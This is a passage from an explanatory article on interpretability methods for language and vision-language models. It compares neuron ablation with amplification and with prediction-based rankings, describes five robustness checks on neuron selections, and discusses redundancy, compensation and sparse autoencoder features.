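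Sometimes raising and lowering a unit's activation both reduce accuracy. He and colleagues scaled the activations of one highly connected unit in InternVL3-1B and five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Accuracy on questions about colour and number fell in both directions, even when the changes were small. They suggest that these units work only within a narrow range. If that's right, increasing their activations doesn't steadily strengthen any one answer, and a removal test alone would not have shown this.

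Combining removal and amplification gives several possible outcomes for a neuron with the label "dog":

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Removal lowers "dog" more than other words, and amplification raises it | The neuron promotes "dog", and the model uses it on these pictures |
| Removal lowers "dog", "cat" and "bus" equally | The neuron serves captions in general, or the model is failing |
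| Removing control neurons lowers "dog" just as much | The test gives no support to this neuron's label |
| Removal changes nothing, but amplification raises "dog" | The neuron can promote the word, but the model may not rely on it, or other neurons may replace it |
| Removal lowers "dog", but amplification doesn't raise it | Later layers may already be at their limit, or the word may need the neuron without the neuron favouring it |
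| Neither has any effect | The neuron probably doesn't matter on its own, but could still be part of a redundant group |

Even the first result doesn't show what activates the neuron, so the experimenter still needs the tests with edited photographs and fixed preceding words.

### When prediction and ablation disagree

A neuron whose activity predicts a word may not be a good candidate for ablation. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, neurons chosen because their descriptions scored highly usually had no more effect than random ones.

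In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared prediction and ablation on the same units. In a text-only task, they gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of the two. They found attention heads that matter for this task, then ranked the individual numbers in those heads' outputs, which they call neurons.

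One ranking came from ablation, which meant setting each number to zero and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The other used information gain, which needs no intervention. It involved sorting each number's values into eight ranges and measuring how much the range reveals about whether the prompt was a network question or simple arithmetic. If half the prompts were of each kind, a number that is always high for one kind and low for the other would provide one bit of information, while an unrelated number would provide none.

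The best predictor was also the most important unit in only one of the five models. In three others, the two rankings had different units in first place, but both units came from the same head. In the fifth, they came from different heads. This comparison is strict, because a tiny difference between two nearly equal scores can change which unit ranks first. Each model also had only one run.

The units chosen by ablation were not reliable predictors either. In four models, a detector based on the top number alone separated network prompts from the rest almost perfectly on new prompts from the same source, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.969 and 1. On records from another source, the area ranged from 0.285 to 0.866 across all five models and was below chance in three. Detectors that used the whole heads stayed at 0.971 or above. This suggests that labels for caption neurons should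 be tested on a second collection of photographs, not just on new pictures from the first.

### Five checks on a short list of neurons

Some methods select a few neurons by training a classifier on all of them at once, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. If two neurons are nearly identical, the classifier tends to keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily, so the neurons it keeps are not necessarily more important than those it drops.

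*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five checks for this problem. It applies them, using text-only questions, to neurons that supposedly indicate when a language model is giving a false answer. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifier kept between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons, depending on the set of questions. In the table, overlap is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the third row, overlap is instead the share of the original selection that reappears.

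| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Look for neurons outside the selection whose activity correlates with a selected one above 0.7 | More than about 30% of selected neurons have such a partner | 19 of 22 have one |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Repeat it with a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons | Overlap below 50% | 0 to 25% |
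| Compare ablation with random neurons from the same layers | Similar effects | Accuracy of 47.2%, against 48.2% with random neurons off and 49.6% with none off |
| Repeat the selection on other data sets and models | Average overlap at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between data sets |

The neurons did predict false answers well on some questions, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.974. Cavus and colleagues conclude that selecting neurons this way is useful for detecting false answers but doesn't identify a unique set of neurons, which seems right.

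The researchers also conclude that switching off the selected neurons has an effect that switching off random neurons doesn't reproduce. The figures in the fourth row are less convincing. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons off, but it also fell by 1.4 points with random neurons off. The significance test compared the selected neurons with the unmodified model, not with the random neurons. Accuracy also fell slightly when the researchers doubled the selected neurons' activations. If the selected neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have made the model more accurate, so the drop in accuracy doesn't fit their label very well.

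All five checks would work for caption neurons. If another neuron responds almost identically to a "dog" neuron, resampling the captions will sometimes assign the label to that other neuron, and a list that contains only one of the two will misrepresent how the model produces the word.

### When other neurons take over

Nearly identical neurons also make ablation harder to interpret, as the example of identical neurons A and C showed. Kadir and colleagues cite language-model studies from 2024 and 2026 that found groups of neurons carrying the same fact, so the model could still recover the fact after losing any one of them.

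Attention heads show a similar pattern in LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model. When Basile and colleagues inverted 16 heads, accuracy at naming textures fell only a little, but when they inverted 32, it fell sharply. If they had tested only 16, the heads would have looked unimportant for this task. They take this as a hint that the model has more redundant heads for textures than for the other things they tested, such as digits and traffic signs.

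One solution is to build a group step by step. Kadir and colleagues switched off the head with the largest effect, then looked for the head that caused the largest further drop with the first one still off, and so on. They stopped when a new head added less than 5 percent of the first head's effect, or after ten heads. This can find a backup that has no effect when switched off alone. The resulting sets shared only a few heads with the sets found by testing heads one at a time, but switching them off was just as damaging. An experimenter could run the same search on caption neurons, starting from a few hundred candidates to limit the number of runs.

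A backup neuron may contribute the same amount whether or not the first neuron is present, or it may contribute more once the first neuron is removed. The second case is compensation in the strict sense, and it can be detected in the logit. Suppose a neuron in the last layer before the output contributes 1.6 to the logit of "dog", but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. The rest of the network has made up the other 1.0. Normalization may account for part of this. When the removed neuron is in an earlier layer, later layers may also respond to the change.

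An experimenter can find which neurons compensate by comparing every later neuron's contribution before and after the ablation. *From Heads to Neurons* already makes this kind of comparison when it disturbs a head, but it counts every increase as zero because the method is meant to find neurons whose contribution falls. Keeping the increases would give a list of possible compensators with very little extra work. In a question-answering test on LLaVA, its whole procedure took about 8 seconds per example, compared with 82 seconds for a method that swaps activations in groups of neurons.

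### Features instead of neurons

If one neuron helps produce both "dog" and "horse", and several neurons together produce "dog", a single neuron may be the wrong unit to label. An alternative is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern, called a feature, can involve many neurons, and a neuron can be part of many features.

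For example, the autoencoder might describe a layer's state on a photograph as 3 times a "dog" pattern plus 1 times a "grass" pattern, with a small remainder it can't reproduce. To switch off the "dog" feature, the experimenter subtracts 3 times its pattern and leaves the rest unchanged, including the remainder. Replacing the whole state with the autoencoder's version would also discard the remainder, and the caption might change for that reason alone.

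Basile and colleagues' method for heads is related, but its dictionary is the model's own vocabulary, so every pattern comes with a word attached. An autoencoder learns its patterns from activations, and someone then has to label them, which brings back all the problems of labelling neurons from their top images.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoder CLIP and found that changing a feature there could steer what LLaVA wrote, with no change to the language model. This amplification test shows that a feature in the image encoder can influence the text, but not whether LLaVA normally relies on that feature to name the object. Testing that would require removing the feature on photographs that contain the object, removing equally active features as controls, and counting the other words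 that change.
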